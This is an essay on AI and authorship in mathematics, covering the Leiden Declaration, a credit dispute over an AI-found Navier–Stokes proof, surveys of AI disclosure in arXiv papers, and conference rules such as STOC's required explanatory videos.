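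Mathematicians have their own statement on the subject, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a September 2025 workshop at Leiden University's Lorentz Center. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, reports that many participants were preoccupied with the growing number of AI proofs, and that journal editors now receive more of them than they can vet. A working group of 16 people published the text on June 2, 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,300 people had signed by about the end of July.

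Alper and colleagues write that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Human authors alone must answer for the correctness of a proof and the completeness of its citations. Because models often leave out their sources, authors should search for the earlier work that made a result possible. If they can't establish whom to credit, they should say so in the paper.

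Harris, a member of the working group, defends this position as a political choice. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (Harris, 2026), he argues that authorship is a social convention, so logic can't determine who qualifies. Large particle physics collaborations have had to invent their own rules. In 1988 one group at Stanford decided to list every physicist in the collaboration as an author on its physics papers, and the engineers on the first paper only. A 1994 policy at another detector required twelve hours of work a week for authorship.

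Harris also gives his own reasons for choosing humans. He thinks an author must intend to be one, so if a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he cites the Bhopal disaster, in which a tank at a chemical plant leaked poisonous gas. Nobody suggested blaming the tank, though courts spent decades deciding who was responsible.

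The second comparison is stronger. A model that plans and revises a proof is not much like a falling pile of blocks, whether or not it has intentions. But people hold companies and their staff responsible for what their equipment does, and there is no obvious reason to treat a wrong proof differently.

Timothy Gowers attended the workshop but did not sign the Leiden Declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalizes its own solutions. He thinks humans would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Tom Hales, who led a project to verify a proof of the Kepler conjecture by computer, gave Harris the same reason for not signing. Both mention the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Gowers says nobody should credit to a human.

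Harris thinks both of them want to open authorship to AI. But Gowers's post comes at least as close to concluding that some theorems might have no owner. He compares these theorems to stars, most of which have no name. He would also change what people get credit for. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt and another works out how to explain the solution, he thinks the second person should get most of the credit, much as readers are grateful to the writer of a beautiful textbook.

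For now, someone still has to take responsibility for a paper with a formal proof, although the thought experiment assumes otherwise. That person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the citations are adequate, and OpenAI's October release had problems with both.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a stricter rule for credit, under which an evaluator should subtract everything that standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if a human did it by hand. Credit would remain for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organizing a theory and taking responsibility. One difficulty is that the standard tools keep improving, so a lemma that earned credit in the spring might earn none by the autumn.

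### A company's name or a model's

AI companies have not followed the Declaration. The original unit distance paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Fortnow that the result was an achievement of the whole company, so it would be wrong to single out the few people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. A reader of Fortnow's blog pointed out that Anthropic named Claude as the author when it announced its own disproof.

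In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science. In a passage that Harris quotes, the company argues that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would be misleading. OpenAI's staff had prepared the manuscripts and formalized the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. One of the people who wrote the Leiden Declaration called this "very clever and extremely political", because OpenAI was accepting all the responsibility and none of the credit.

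If a company is listed as the author, it can correct or withdraw the paper, as OpenAI did with several of its October results, but readers can't tell from its name which person understands the argument. Listing Claude gives more information about where the mathematics came from but identifies nobody who can answer for it. The ACM would accept neither, because it excludes AI systems as authors and does not currently permit collective authorship.

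Fortnow thinks OpenAI could submit such a paper to a journal if it listed everyone who had worked on the model, with one person to handle the legal questions. His precedent is a paper on the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly three thousand names at the end. But once a company releases a model to the public, he regards it as a tool. He thinks an outsider who solves a problem with it should disclose its role but need not list the company.

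### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force. This settles the problem because two of its four official versions allow such a force.

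Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, had worked towards the same goal for about a year. They used several language models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In August they proved that a smooth force can cause a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing breakdowns with rougher forces.

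OpenAI says its researchers began the effort on September 1, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents settled a version of the Euler question that has no external force in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean check took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

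OpenAI contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster on September 6, believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. The conversations went badly. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own results the next day, 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, as Quanta Magazine reports. Buckmaster also published a statement about the calls, to which Bubeck replied. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets out both sides:

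| Point | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Human input | Bubeck said there had been very little, but a whole team had worked on the problem | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics |
| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge "removed from authorship" | Bubeck thought only that an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's proof |
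| Remark about Buckmaster's career | It was a threat | It was a very poor choice of words, which Bubeck retracted on the spot |
| Drafts that the pair had put into Codex | Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer | Nobody looked at them, but OpenAI can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use helped improve its models |

The two accounts of human input conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, noticed which one was promising and moved ideas between groups, and they could have done all this without supplying any mathematics. The phrase "very little human input" understates that work, though it may fairly describe their part in writing the proof.

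Both sides agree that OpenAI offered Buckmaster the chance to write up its Navier–Stokes proof, and that Alpöge's job at Anthropic was an obstacle. Buckmaster declined the offer, and it is hard to reconcile with the principle OpenAI had announced that summer. If it is misleading to claim human authorship of a machine's proof, making Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten version could also mislead readers unless the paper clearly explained that his contribution was the exposition.

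OpenAI recognizes that Buckmaster and Alpöge got their Euler result first, and does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. The society called the result a milestone but was troubled that other mathematicians could not use the model.

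In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford recommends separating three complaints that people tend to combine: competition, proper attribution, and the handling of ideas shared in confidence. He writes that mathematicians have always raced each other and that some have taken ideas from conversations, occasionally without realizing it. He compares a person who forgets a conversation and later "rediscovers" its main idea to a model that has the conversation in its training data. He does not claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes.

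OpenAI admits to competing after it heard a rumor. Its paper cites the most closely related earlier work, which answers part of the complaint about attribution. The question about confidentiality is still open. TNW suggests it would help to know which Codex plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from those plans, and what the agents' logs contain. Without that information, outsiders can't confirm or rule out an influence, as with the unfinished draft in the dispute over the Jacobian counterexample.

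Several thousand people signed a letter opposing a Caltech event at which student teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. They objected partly because they feared that AI companies would take credit for the students' work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the organizers and some of the critics then redesigned the event together. OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer sponsors, and the teams will instead look for new proofs of old results.

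### What papers disclose

Readers of an ordinary paper depend on its AI statement to learn what a model did. Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University wanted to know how many papers have one. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes how he opened every new paper in two categories of arXiv, the website where mathematicians post their work before publication, from September 14 to 18, 2026. There were 152 papers, by around 300 authors:

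| AI statement | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| The authors used no AI | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| They used AI only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| They used AI for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks the last figure is probably too low, because some authors who used AI will not have mentioned it. Assuming the statements are accurate, the true share could be anywhere from 35% (if none of the authors who said nothing about AI used it for mathematics) to 91% (if all of them did). Very few authors wrote that they had used no AI, so readers can infer almost nothing when a paper doesn't mention it.

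He then wrote individually to each paper's authors. He asked those without a statement to add one, even if they had not used AI, and suggested improvements to some of the existing statements. By the time he published his results, he had received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, and an arXiv editor promised to look into the matter. One author reported that AI had found a link they had not noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Some authors refused on principle to name the model they had used.

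In late November, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. In De Bie's sample, 40% disclosed some use of AI, including use for language alone. The two figures cover different sets of papers, so they don't measure a trend precisely. Even if disclosure increased in the ten weeks between them, mathematicians may have been using AI more, disclosing it more often, or both. Springer told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year.

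De Bie recommends treating the disclosure statement like a methods section. It should identify the models, the theorems or sections they helped with, and whether they were used to explore, prove or review. He warns that "proofreading" is ambiguous because it can mean checking the grammar or the mathematics. Authors should also disclose money or early access from an AI company. *mathAIdisclose*, a CTAN package for the typesetting system LaTeX, produces a standard disclosure with references to particular lemmas and theorems.

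### Whether to make disclosure compulsory

William Kretschmer of the University of Texas at Austin wants every journal and conference in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. He writes in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that the matter became urgent for him when he helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected, and at least 12 of the 42 papers he had to review were poor and relied heavily on AI.

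Half of those 12 submissions were easy to recognize. The others took more work, and one received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs were empty. Another submission's authors admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether AI-generated papers could get past human referees, and they planned to use the referees' comments to train their model.

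SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer considers its policy too vague to have been useful. Authors who broke it rarely faced consequences, and few who followed it gave enough detail. His own essay opens with the kind of statement he wants, which names GPT-5.6 Sol and lists what he used it for, such as finding legal precedents and recalling words he knew only by their definitions.

One objection to disclosure is that dishonest authors can lie, and referees have no reliable way to find out. Kretschmer accepts that disclosure won't solve every problem. It would still help honest authors by specifying exactly what to report, and it would give conferences clearer grounds to act against people they catch.

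Disclosing AI use in detail may hurt honest authors, though. If evaluators follow Guo and discount whatever a tool could have done, they can use a detailed statement to start identifying that work. Guo's rule avoids part of this problem because it discounts the same work whether or not the author used AI. A less careful evaluator might discount only the papers that disclose AI use, which would give authors a reason not to disclose it.

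Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, object on narrower grounds. They accept that there are good general reasons for disclosure but argue that these don't apply when AI only helps with the writing, where they consider a mandate unnecessary and counterproductive. This is compatible with compulsory disclosure for proofs, provided one can separate help with the writing from help with the mathematics, which isn't always easy. For example, when Kearns and Roth's tool turned their sketches into formal statements, it was doing both.

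Guo agrees with De Bie that authors should disclose what a tool did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, but thinks a public statement normally shouldn't advertise a particular product. There is still good reason to name the model, because the models in Woolf's test disagreed about the same correct counterexample, so "an AI checked the proof" means little unless readers know which model was used.

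### Explaining the paper on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), another leading conference, goes beyond written statements by requiring a video for every paper at its 2027 meeting, in which an author explains the paper. In explaining its new policies, STOC said that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee worried that people who did this would be unable to answer basic questions about their own talks.

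STOC asks for a 20 to 30 minute video covering the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the hardest steps. At least one listed author must present and be visible. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but not to give the talk. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and the video can't supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

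STOC's call for papers requires all authors to be human and makes them fully responsible for the contents. They may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. No one may submit more than five papers, and every submission is public. The two previous meetings each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new policies, and STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions.

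The video rule resembles Tao's rule of thumb about expert-level talks. It requires authors to demonstrate that they can answer for a result, whereas publishers only require them to promise it. It doesn't test who had the ideas, so a mathematician who has thoroughly studied a model's proof should pass, while one who found a proof unaided but explains it badly might fail.

A recording is easier to prepare for than an interview because nobody can interrupt with a question. An author could read out a script that a model wrote, and only one author has to appear. The rule would still have been awkward for the people who submitted a paper to SODA without reading it. It might also have delayed Alpöge, who published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis before he had mastered the mathematics around it.
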